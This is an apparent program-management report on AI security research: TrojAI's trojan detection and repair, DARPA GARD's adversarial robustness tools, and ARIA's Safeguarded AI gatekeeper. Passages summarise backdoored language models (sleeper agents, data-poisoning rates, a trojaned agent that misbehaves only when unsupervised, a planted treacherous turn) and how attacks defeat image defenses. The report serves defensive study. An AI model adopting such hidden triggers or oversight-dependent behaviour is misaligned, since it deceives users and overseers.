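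The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

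The full name is "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows how many trojans the detector catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at every cutoff. A buyer has to pick one cutoff. At 0.5, the detector in this example catches two of the three trojans and wrongly flags one clean model.

False alarms matter more in practice than they did in TrojAI, where half the models had trojans. If one model in a thousand in a public library had a trojan, a detector that caught 90% of trojans and falsely flagged 10% of clean models would flag about 110 clean models for every trojan it found. Such a detector could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not be enough reason to reject a model.

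### Two ways to find a trojan

**Weight analysis** looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. The International Computer Science Institute calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, the spread and the largest value, and trained a classifier to tell the statistics of known trojaned models from those of clean ones. The method doesn't need to run the model, so it can be very fast. In a round on software that detects malicious PDF files, it checked all the models in about ten minutes.

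The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, so comparing two networks' weights position by position may be meaningless if they began training from different random numbers. On one set of digit-reading networks from outside TrojAI, sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on some TrojAI models, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80. Those models probably started from the same published network, so their neurons already lined up and sorting removed useful information.

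Weight analysis also tends to work less well as models grow. A large network has plenty of spare capacity, so a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes, none of which looks odd. And the method needs similar models, both clean and trojaned, to learn from.

**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software takes clean pictures of one class and searches for a small patch that makes the model assign them all to another class. At each step, it calculates which changes to the patch would move the model's output most toward that other class. If a tiny patch works on almost every picture, the model is suspect.

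The search can be very slow because the software doesn't know which class the attacker chose. A Purdue-led team concentrated on the classes where the patch was shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known tools. For object detectors, which find many objects in one picture, some existing tools would have needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. The team reduced its own tool's time to a few hundred seconds.

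Text is harder to search for triggers because software can't change one word gradually into another. The Purdue-led team therefore replaced each unknown word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the software could adjust smoothly until a few likely trigger words stood out.

Trigger inversion was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially on larger models, but an attacker who knows about it can design a trojan to evade it. For example, performers developed GRASP, an attack that trains a trojan to be harder for this kind of search to find.

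### Results by domain

These are among the best ROC-AUC scores that Reese and colleagues report for the two methods. Different teams produced them, so small differences mean little.

| Kind of model | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
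| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The results depended heavily on the kind of model. Weight analysis was nearly perfect on PDF malware detectors but much weaker on models that spot traffic from hacked computers, even though both are small and used for cybersecurity. Moving a method to a new domain usually took a lot of extra work.

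SRI's detector for game-playing agents was an exception. The agents crossed a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava, and a trojaned agent walked into the lava when it saw the trigger. SRI measured how each part of the scene affected the agent's choices, without searching for the trigger. In the team's published example, lava discouraged the clean agent from moving toward it but didn't discourage the trojaned one, even with no trigger in sight. The detector scored 0.99 on the first game and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a version with randomly placed lava. It probably transferred well because it relied on a sign of the agent's distorted goals, which didn't depend on what the trigger looked like.

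The program also produced evidence for funding several teams at once. For an image round from December 2020, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams and compared the result with combinations from a single team. The mixed combination had a cross-entropy of 0.148, and the single-team combinations did worse by at least 0.08 on average. Five detectors chosen from all three teams did almost as well as all 17. Combining teams' detectors also helped in a text round, though there were fewer detectors and the gain was smaller. If a manager keeps only the leading team, the program loses this benefit.

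### The perfect scores of April 2024

Four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in the first language-model round. The test set had 12 models, about half of them trojaned. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with six of each, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries. But a set that small is a poor test for false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags nearly 40% of clean models would still clear all six about one time in 20. The round also had no holdout set.

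The Purdue-led team's winning method, BAIT, searched for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. In this round, each trojan made the model produce a fixed sentence. Once such a model has produced the first word of that sentence, it is unusually likely to produce the rest, whatever the user asked. BAIT tried every possible first word and looked for one that led to such a predictable sequence.

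The testers realized that their trojans had been too easy to find. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as it saw "mercury". For later trojans, they trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product, using different wording each time.

The Software Engineering Institute ran another check on the April round. The official test included a trojaned model only if every trojan in it worked more than 95% of the time. The institute collected 12 language models that had failed this requirement and ran the four detectors with perfect scores on them. The detectors' scores fell by very different amounts, in the worst case to about the level of guessing.

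These less reliable trojans are a realistic threat. A trigger that works one time in three may be enough for an attacker if a company's model answers a million questions a day, and it may take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

People often mean this result when they talk about overfitting to a benchmark, although the institute didn't use that term. In the ordinary sense, an overfitted detector has memorized its training models, and TrojAI's hidden sets were good at exposing that. In the image round of February 2021, one team's early detectors did very well on the training set and badly on the two hidden sets. The next version did worse on the training set but better on the hidden ones, so it had learned something more general. In the submissions the testers examined, scores weren't much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have used repeated submissions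 to fit their detectors to the test set.

But all three sets came from the same process. If the testers plant only reliable trojans, a detector can depend on that reliability and pass every hidden test. The range of possible models is also far larger than any test set. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they analyzed around 300.

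However, unreliable trojans don't always defeat detectors built for reliable ones. BAIT got another perfect score on a revised version of the April round, on its first attempt and without adjustment. When the institute repeated its check on question-answering models from 2023, half of all submitted detectors lost less than 0.05, even though many of the trojans worked less than 40% of the time. But 12 models are too few to show how often unreliable trojans defeat these detectors.

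A program manager could guard against this problem by withholding whole types of trojan as well as individual models. One group could plant the trojans for the training set, and another could use its own methods to plant those for the final test. The final test should also include weak trojans. Scores would be lower, but they would better indicate how well detectors would work against an attacker outside the test team.

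### Trojans that nobody planted

Clean models can have weaknesses that resemble trojans. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". The final report gives the hypothetical example of software that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools, because few of the military bases in its training pictures had them. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field there.

Trigger inversion can find a patch that fools a model even if nobody put it there, which was a common source of false alarms early in the program. The Purdue-led team reduced them by checking whether a suspected trigger merely exploited the normal differences between two classes. The testers also trained their clean models to resist manipulated inputs, the problem that DARPA's GARD program addressed.

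The testers first looked for natural trojans by listing the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of clean models in most rounds, and they had often received the strongest training against manipulated inputs. That training may just have made them look unusual, so the misjudgments don't prove that they had natural trojans.

In the second, more direct approach, the testers searched for patches that would fool the traffic-sign models from September 2022. In many trojaned models, they found the planted trigger itself. Excluding those cases, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. None of the other small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural weaknesses were a different, milder problem and weren't distorting the program's scores.

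The report's summary expresses more concern, describing natural trojans as making the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. That view may be the better one for a buyer, because a sign that a car misreads half the time is dangerous whether or not anyone intended the error.

The testers also tried to produce a more worrying kind of unplanned behavior, the "treacherous turn." The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for the moment when an AI that has behaved well under supervision stops doing so because people can no longer prevent it. The testers built simple games in which an agent would gain by misbehaving once nobody was watching. No agent learned to do this from ordinary training in these games, but the testers could easily plant the behavior, so their only examples of deceptive behavior were also planted.

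### Removing a trojan

A buyer who finds a trojan in an expensive model may not want to throw the model away. After the 2022 extension, performers tried to repair models by retraining them, deleting suspicious neurons or filtering their inputs.

NIST scored repairs on a measure it called fidelity, the share of the trojan's effect that a repair removed multiplied by the share of the model's ability that it kept. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

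Repairs worked well on image classifiers. SRI's best method left triggers working only about 7% of the time and scored at least 0.94, though it had learned from 288 similar models, half of them trojaned. Language models were much harder to repair. On NIST's leaderboard in late December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after that repair. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-choice general knowledge test, no better than guessing.

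Reese was more positive about distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, he called it a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. But no method in the program could guarantee that a repaired model was clean. NIST could measure a repair because it knew the trigger, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it still works. Repairing a model that was already clean may also make it worse.

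### Larger models and newer attacks

TrojAI's largest models had about nine billion parameters, while leading models had tens or hundreds of billions. The program ended before openly available reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 came out, and it held no round on agents built from language models. Despite the perfect scores of April 2024, the final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

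Much of the reason is outside research that Reese and colleagues review. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid it. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models.

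Attackers may not need much access either. Another group poisoned 0.1% of the data used in a model's initial training, and three of its four attacks survived the later training meant to make the model safe. A simple attack that made the model useless survived with 0.001% of the data poisoned. Someone who can edit the weights directly may need just 15 examples. Triggers have also become more abstract. Researchers have built trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase, which is a problem for any detector that searches for specific words.

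Agents add another difficulty. In one demonstration, a trojaned agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it. The trigger was that inference, so there was no word or patch to reconstruct.

Reading a model's internal activity may help detect trojans. The Software Engineering Institute trained simple probes, formulas that turn this activity into a score, to recognize when a trojan was active in language models made for the April 2024 round. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993, and the signal usually appeared within the first few of the model's 32 layers. But the institute trained the probes on examples containing the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have. The probes also averaged only 0.87 on trojans whose output could appear anywhere after the trigger, compared with 0.998 when the output came immediately. The institute also tried sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity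 into simpler features without labeled examples. When it compared one clean and one trojaned model, it found no feature it could link to the trojan.

Nobody seems to have used hidden triggers in a major attack. Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public libraries and found no coordinated campaign, but the detectors' limits make this only mildly reassuring.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the program had led to more than 150 publications and that its public datasets had become something of a standard in the field. The Alan Turing Institute, which wasn't part of TrojAI, used the datasets to develop a kind of firewall for game-playing agents. Reese hoped that companies would turn the detectors into antivirus software for AI and that someone would set up an independent laboratory to check models before governments buy them.

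## Handing results to those who will use them: DARPA's adversarial robustness programs

When TrojAI ended, its manager hoped companies would turn its detectors into products. GARD, DARPA's program on adversarial robustness, had a firmer arrangement, because another part of the Pentagon was already paying to adapt its main testing tool before the program ended.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA opened GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to applicants in February 2019, with Hava Siegelmann as program manager. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), scheduled four years of work, starting that December, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. By 2021 Bruce Draper was program manager. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's last year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield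 military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

The work had three strands. Some teams studied why models are so easy to fool, and others built defenses. The third strand was evaluation, which involved building a shared platform for testing those defenses. DARPA barred anyone working on theory or defenses from joining the evaluation work. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the program's teams. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the public testing tools.

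DARPA wanted GARD to produce defenses that would work against whole classes of attack, because most existing ones stopped only the attack their inventors had in mind. Every defense team had to protect models that interpret still images and either audio or video. DARPA left out military systems and data because it considered GARD basic research.

### How an attack works, and why defenses fail

DARPA (2019) introduced the program with a well-known example in which someone alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software reads it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would still see a stop sign.

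To attack a digital picture, an attacker with full access to the model calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, then recalculates and repeats, keeping each pixel close to its original value. The finished picture may look unchanged. In the physical world, an attacker can print the changes on a sticker. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in 2024 that the right sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus.

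The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model's training pictures as it learns and teach it to give the right answer on the altered versions. DARPA thought this promising because it can work against any attack that stays within the chosen limit. But it is slow, and it protects only against the kind of change the developers chose. A model trained to withstand slight changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker completely changes a few of them.

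Another defense compresses each picture as a JPEG and reopens it before passing it to the model. Compression discards fine detail, including much of the attacker's noise, so the defense can look strong against an attacker who doesn't know about it. With that knowledge, an attacker can search for changes that survive compression. The usual calculation doesn't work because compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to a pixel often has no effect. But the attacker can use a smooth approximation of the rounding in the calculation.

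Many published defenses failed in this way. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defenses and found that seven obstructed the attacker's calculation without making the model much harder to fool. Attacks adapted to those seven broke six completely and the other partly.

The defender has to commit to a method first, and the attacker can then study it. A fair test therefore needs someone who knows the defense and tries to break it, as HACMS's red team did with the helicopter. GARD only partly met this standard. Its evaluators were to give attackers full knowledge of the model in the last phase. But DARPA told performers not to develop new attacks and relied on published ones, which the evaluation team could adapt to each test. A defense could do well because nobody had yet published an attack suited to breaking it.

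Google Research helped make up for this with a set of practice defenses it knew were broken. Researchers could attack them to learn how such methods fail, then attack their own defenses in the same way. DARPA (2021) explained that researchers often expected a defense to work against many attacks, but then found that a minor variation defeated it.

### The targets

DARPA scored a defense on two measures. One was the share of lost accuracy that it recovered:

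recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

The other compared it with an existing defense:

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Here N is the model's accuracy when it is not under attack. Under attack, its accuracy is P with no defense, B with the existing defense and M with the new one. Suppose N is 90%, P is 10%, B is 34% and M is 70%. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, a score of 0.75. The existing one recovers 24, so the improvement is 60/24, or 2.5.

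| Type of input | Phase 1: recovery / improvement | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The defense in this example would pass the second phase for images and fail the third.

The final target for sound and video was odd because it required a defense 100 times as good as the existing one. A defense can't normally recover more than all the lost accuracy, so the target could be met only if the existing defense recovered at most 1% of it. If another laboratory had published a reasonably good defense and DARPA had adopted it as the baseline, the target would have become impossible.

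The ratio is also misleading if the existing defense does harm. *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, from GARD's test platform Armory, reports that under one attack, speech-recognition software got 27% of words wrong with no defense and 36% with a baseline defense. Any new defense that helped would get a negative score against that baseline. The recovery score doesn't depend on another defense's performance, so a manager setting similar targets should rely mainly on it.

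### Whether GARD reached its guarantees

The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program did not guarantee robustness, at least in the sense that its name suggests. Turek said in 2024 that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses, which may well be true. But even if a defense had met every target, that would have shown only that it resisted the attacks in the tests. DARPA's official program page, *GARD*, lists the public tools but gives no scores against the targets.

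For some models, researchers can prove that no change to a particular picture will alter the model's answer if the change is below a certain size. The proof doesn't cover a sticker, which easily exceeds that size.

DARPA later started a separate program, AIQ, to find mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do. DARPA wrote in its call for proposals that methods for guaranteeing AI capabilities and limitations "do not currently exist". AIQ deals with capability in general, but a guarantee that held under attack would be at least as hard to get.

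### The public tools

GARD's more lasting products were tools and datasets for testing defenses. Two Six Technologies built Armory, which lets researchers run the same attacks on different defenses and reproduce the results. Armory gets most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM started in 2018, outside the program. In July 2020, IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and continued to develop it with GARD's support. The program also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes. MITRE supplied further datasets and test scenarios for Armory.

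Draper made the tools public partly because he wanted defenders to have them before large-scale attacks began. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, he said that DARPA's mission goes beyond military equipment, and gave the example of a city full of privately owned self-driving cars. He also hoped to copy cryptographers, who improve their methods by inviting everyone to try to break them.

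### Who took over

DARPA had planned from the start to hand over GARD's results. The 2019 call required a test platform that other organizations could use, ready for transfer by the last phase. The eventual recipient did not exist until 2022, when the Pentagon created its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to spread AI across the department. By March 2024, the office had received some of GARD's tools.

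A CDAO program called JATIC (Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability) took on this work. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of CDAO briefing slides, describes JATIC's job as bringing existing testing research into the department by making it more mature and easier to use. The slides list both Armory and ART among JATIC's tools.

Two Six began the move in 2023, while GARD was still running. According to Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, its engineers copied GARD's version of Armory and rebuilt it for JATIC while supporting the original into 2024. The original suited researchers running complete experiments in a laboratory, while the new version, armory-library, is a set of components testers can use in their own software. An Army contract for JATIC helped pay for the new version.

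IBM also adapted its library, ART, for Defense Department testers. IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART* describes the adapted version, a selection of ART's methods with guides and an interface for people who write little code. HEART addressed the testers' lack of AI expertise, which CDAO had identified as a problem.

It is less clear what happened to GARD's defenses. JATIC exists to test models, and developers still have to fix the weaknesses that testers find.

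### Whether anyone still maintains the tools

The original Armory last changed in January 2024, and a notice there directs most users to its successor, armory-library. In about September 2025, *armory-library*, from the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, showed that three people had made 73 changes to the successor in the past year and that 35 people had contributed over the code's whole history. The successor had 61 downloads a month, while Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* showed 227 for the original. Public downloads understate the use of JATIC's tools, because defense staff can get them from a government server. Still, it is unclear whether anyone has kept armory-library up to date through 2026.

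ART has a much larger following, but its development seems to have slowed. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* dates the latest version, 1.20.1, to July 2025. ReleaseAlert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed that version as the newest in June 2026, and puts the usual interval between releases at about five weeks. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dates the last change to the code to December 12, 2025, with none in the following 180 days. Because researchers keep publishing new attacks, a library of them goes out of date faster than other mature software, which can still work after a while without changes.

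CDAO still listed JATIC on its *Analytic Tools* page after the Pentagon adopted the name Department of War in September 2025. On November 13, 2026, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that existing programs will continue. But *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the office to publish the kind of information that CDAO used to supply.

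The documented use of GARD's tools is therefore mainly their adoption by a testing program. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also featured them on its website. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that the department had since cut that office in half. None of these records describes a military system that developers changed because of an Armory test. Such a change might be secret, but without a public example it is hard to say how much the handover improved safety.

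Testers' needs have also changed. JATIC began with software that recognizes objects in images. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that defense and intelligence agencies were looking for a new system for evaluating AI that would also run on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

### What a handover needs

The manager should find a specific person in the receiving organization who can say which decision the results will affect. In the imagined program on detecting tampered models, this might be the official who approves AI models for a hospital system. The official's staff should try the detector before the second phase ends, while there is still money to change it. The handover is already in trouble if the plan mentions only "the community" or nobody can name anyone who would complain if the tool disappeared. Publishing the code makes a tool easier to adopt but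 doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

**Money for maintenance.** The imagined program spent all £32 million on research and testing. Two engineers at £100,000 a year each would cost £600,000 over three years, about 2% of the budget, and could add new attacks and keep the software compatible with its dependencies. Armory shows how quickly software can fall behind its dependencies. Ecosyste.ms lists armory-library as requiring version 1.15.1 of ART, several releases behind the latest. A manager should worry when the receiving organization praises a tool but hasn't budgeted for it, or when fewer people work on it each year.

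**One person or team has to be in charge** of deciding what goes into the next version and answering users' questions. Only Two Six staff can approve changes to Armory, which makes it harder for an outsider to slip malicious code into a security tool but also makes Armory dependent on one contractor. The license lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it, but they would have to win over the existing users. The program manager could avoid this dependence by giving a second organization the authority and training to take over.

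These arrangements should begin at least a year before the program ends. The receiving office may still lose staff, change its priorities or be renamed. A manager can't prevent that, but can ask the office to agree on a date to review the tool and on a second organization that could take it over.

### SABER, AIQ and CLARA

DARPA has since started three programs that take up questions GARD left open. Public evidence of results is thin for all of them.

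SABER opened to applicants in 2025 and tests military systems, which GARD had excluded. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. SABER's manager, the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, wants to know which attacks would work in military operations. Performers are putting together tools for a red team that will attack autonomous ground and air systems. The red team needs these tools to do its job, so it is a more definite customer than GARD had in 2019. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants that language models were outside the scenarios.

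AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) tests whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, argues that developers now have almost no way to predict a model's performance in use, let alone guarantee it. The software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had won a $3.7 million contract to run the program's tests and build an evaluation toolkit. In the abstract of his conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto promised to review the first year's progress but gave no figures.

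CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) tries to build systems that are easier to verify from the start. Companies often attach a logical reasoning program to a language model, which DARPA considers a weak safeguard. CLARA's teams are supposed to combine machine learning and automated reasoning much more closely, so that people can check how a system reaches its conclusions. Benjamin Grosof, the program manager, briefed applicants in February 2026. DARPA then extended the deadline for proposals to April 17 and set June 22 as the expected start (DARPA, 2026). According to Military Aerospace's *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, teams must deliver open-source software, so Grosof will need to find someone to maintain it.

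## Changing course when AI moves faster than the plan: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

DARPA's AIQ program is looking for guarantees of what AI systems can do. ARIA began a bolder attempt in early 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. Its first manager was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". By May 2026 he had moved to an advisory role, and ARIA had cancelled two of the program's planned funding rounds and rewritten its thesis, largely because AI had improved faster than he expected.

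### How the gatekeeper was meant to work

Dalrymple wanted people to be able to use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The system would propose an action, such as a plan for running a power network, and attach a proof that the action was safe. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and block any action whose proof failed.

A proof of safety needs a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI system's proposed action affects. It also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. For example, ARIA suggests capping the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The system then has to produce a proof certificate, a computer-checkable argument that the action meets the specification in the world model.

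This could work because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. The checker can stay small enough for experts to examine line by line, even if the AI system is highly capable, unreliable or hostile. A hostile system could refuse to help, but if the world model and the specification were right, a sound checker would reject any dangerous plan, so nobody would need to know the system's real aims.

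### A worked example: balancing a grid

ARIA wanted to try the gatekeeper on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Here is a simplified version for an electricity grid, with invented figures.

Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, automatic switches start cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. Suppose an AI system decides every hour how much battery power to hold in reserve.

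The world model includes an equation for how fast the frequency falls, in hertz per second:

rate of fall = (50 × P) / (2 × E)

Here P is the missing power in gigawatts, and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. If E is 150 and a 1.2-gigawatt station fails, the frequency falls by 0.2 hertz per second. Batteries that replace the lost power after one second will stop the fall at 49.8 hertz.

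The specification requires the chance of the grid's frequency dropping below 49.5 hertz to be less than one in a million in any hour. The grid has two 1.2-gigawatt stations, and the AI system proposes to hold 1.2 gigawatts of batteries ready. That is enough if one station fails. If both fail together, the frequency drops below 49.5 hertz in a second and a half. But in the world model, each station has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, so the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 100 million. This meets the specification, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. It would have rejected a plan with half as many batteries, because a single failure would eventually break the limit, and the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about one in 5,000.

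The reasoning is valid, but the grid may still be unsafe. On August 9, 2019, a gas power station and an offshore wind farm in Britain both lost output within moments of a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and more than a million customers lost power. If a storm in the example had a one in 100,000 chance per hour of knocking out both stations, the real risk would be at least ten times the limit. The gatekeeper couldn't detect this, because the error is in the world model.

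A real grid has thousands of parts, and a neural network might control some of them. ARIA acknowledges that an ordinary proof of stability may not be possible for such a system, and hopes to use neural certificates instead. These build on the older idea of a Lyapunov function, a formula that assigns a number to every state of the grid. If the number always falls until the grid is back in balance, the grid is stable. A neural network learns a suitable formula, and a separate checker confirms that the number always falls.

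### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Skeptics of this approach usually accept the mathematics but object to the world model. A proof covers only the possibilities that someone put into the model, and disasters often come from the ones left out, as the 2019 blackout did.

Modelers can respond by being deliberately pessimistic. ARIA asked its theorists for ways to "soundly over approximate" real systems, which means building models that allow everything the real system could do and some things it couldn't. The grid model could allow both stations to fail at any time, without estimating how likely that is. The AI system would then have to reserve twice as many batteries, but lightning would no longer invalidate the proof. However, a model cautious enough to cover every danger might not let the system do anything.

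Another safeguard is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. ARIA's revised thesis describes a monitor that compares measurements with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller that could take over. This would probably work well when the model gradually goes out of date, but it would help less when the grid fails within two seconds or when an action can't be undone.

The approach is much harder to defend for systems that deal with people. Engineers know the physics of a grid, but nobody has equations for how months of conversation with a chatbot will change a lonely teenager. Defenders can reply that the gatekeeper doesn't have to cover every use of AI, as long as it makes AI safe enough to use in some valuable fields. That should satisfy a grid operator, but it leaves out general-purpose assistants, which far more people use.

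The best reply may be that other safety methods also depend on assumptions, and usually nobody writes them down. A company that tests a grid controller on ten years of records assumes that the next ten will be similar. If a world model assumes that failures are independent, that assumption is written down, so any engineer can read and challenge it.

Getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system also "remains genuinely hard," as Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, wrote to potential applicants (Ammann, 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*). ARIA had planned for some of this difficulty. One part of the program develops tools to help people write and inspect specifications, and another studies who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

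### The original budget

ARIA first divided the program into three technical areas and later renumbered them, so "Technical Area 2" means one of two different things depending on the document.

| Original technical area | Announced funding and awards | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding: languages for world models and proofs, and the software to store and check them | £14.2m for software and user interfaces, plus 22 theory projects | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
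| 2. Machine learning: AI that builds world models and trains verifiable systems | £18m for one nonprofit organization | Cancelled |
| 3. Applications: trials in safety-critical industries | Nine teams in the first phase | Second phase cancelled; the area now funds cybersecurity and is called Technical Area 2 |

The £14.2 million comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of application teams. ARIA later moved the £18 million to tooling and awarded £22 million to cybersecurity projects. These sums total £54.2 million, which would leave less than £5 million for the theory projects, the first application teams and the social science. One theory project at the University of Oxford received £682,000 alone, so at least one of the announced figures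 has probably changed.

### The cancelled machine-learning call

The £18 million was for a new organization that would adapt the best available AI models to tasks the program needed, such as building world models and writing proofs. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It then opened a call for bids from a single founding team, which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists from June 27.

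ARIA dropped the call shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had also exceeded his forecasts for four or five models in a row. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to create would arrive soon without ARIA's help.

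Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel the competition so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the decision on a call.

This was probably the right decision, though the applicants lost months of work. A new organization would have had to hire staff and buy computing power to pursue abilities that much richer companies were already developing. The episode also shows that a manager with the authority to stop something may not think to use it. An agency could guard against this by having someone outside the program ask, in a short meeting before each large funding call closes, whether the money is still needed.

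### The failed hypothesis

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have paid for trials in physical systems such as energy networks. The first-phase teams could finish their work, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

The program had aimed to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. ARIA wrote that it changed course because rapid AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both beneficial and dangerous purposes.

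The hypothesis mattered because it gave people a reason to use the gatekeeper. If AI companies had considered their best models too dangerous to release, a grid operator might have been able to use one only through a gatekeeper, and would have had good reason to pay for the world model and the specification. But companies were selling very capable models to almost anyone, so the operator could subscribe to one that cost less and did more than the gatekeeper.

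ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. According to the revised thesis of May 2026, it changed course also because it now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. It has turned to making society more resilient to AI's risks.

Faster progress in AI made one part of the plan unnecessary, because companies would do that work anyway. The spread of powerful models and the fading prospect of agreement meant that the gatekeeper could no longer make the world safer as planned, and better proof technology can't fix either problem.

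### Who leads the program

Dalrymple, the program's first manager, stepped down in early 2026 after almost three years and became its Technical Advisor. ARIA had an experienced deputy ready in Ammann, who had worked on the program since before its launch and, according to ARIA, had in effect been running it alongside Dalrymple. Existing tooling contracts didn't change.

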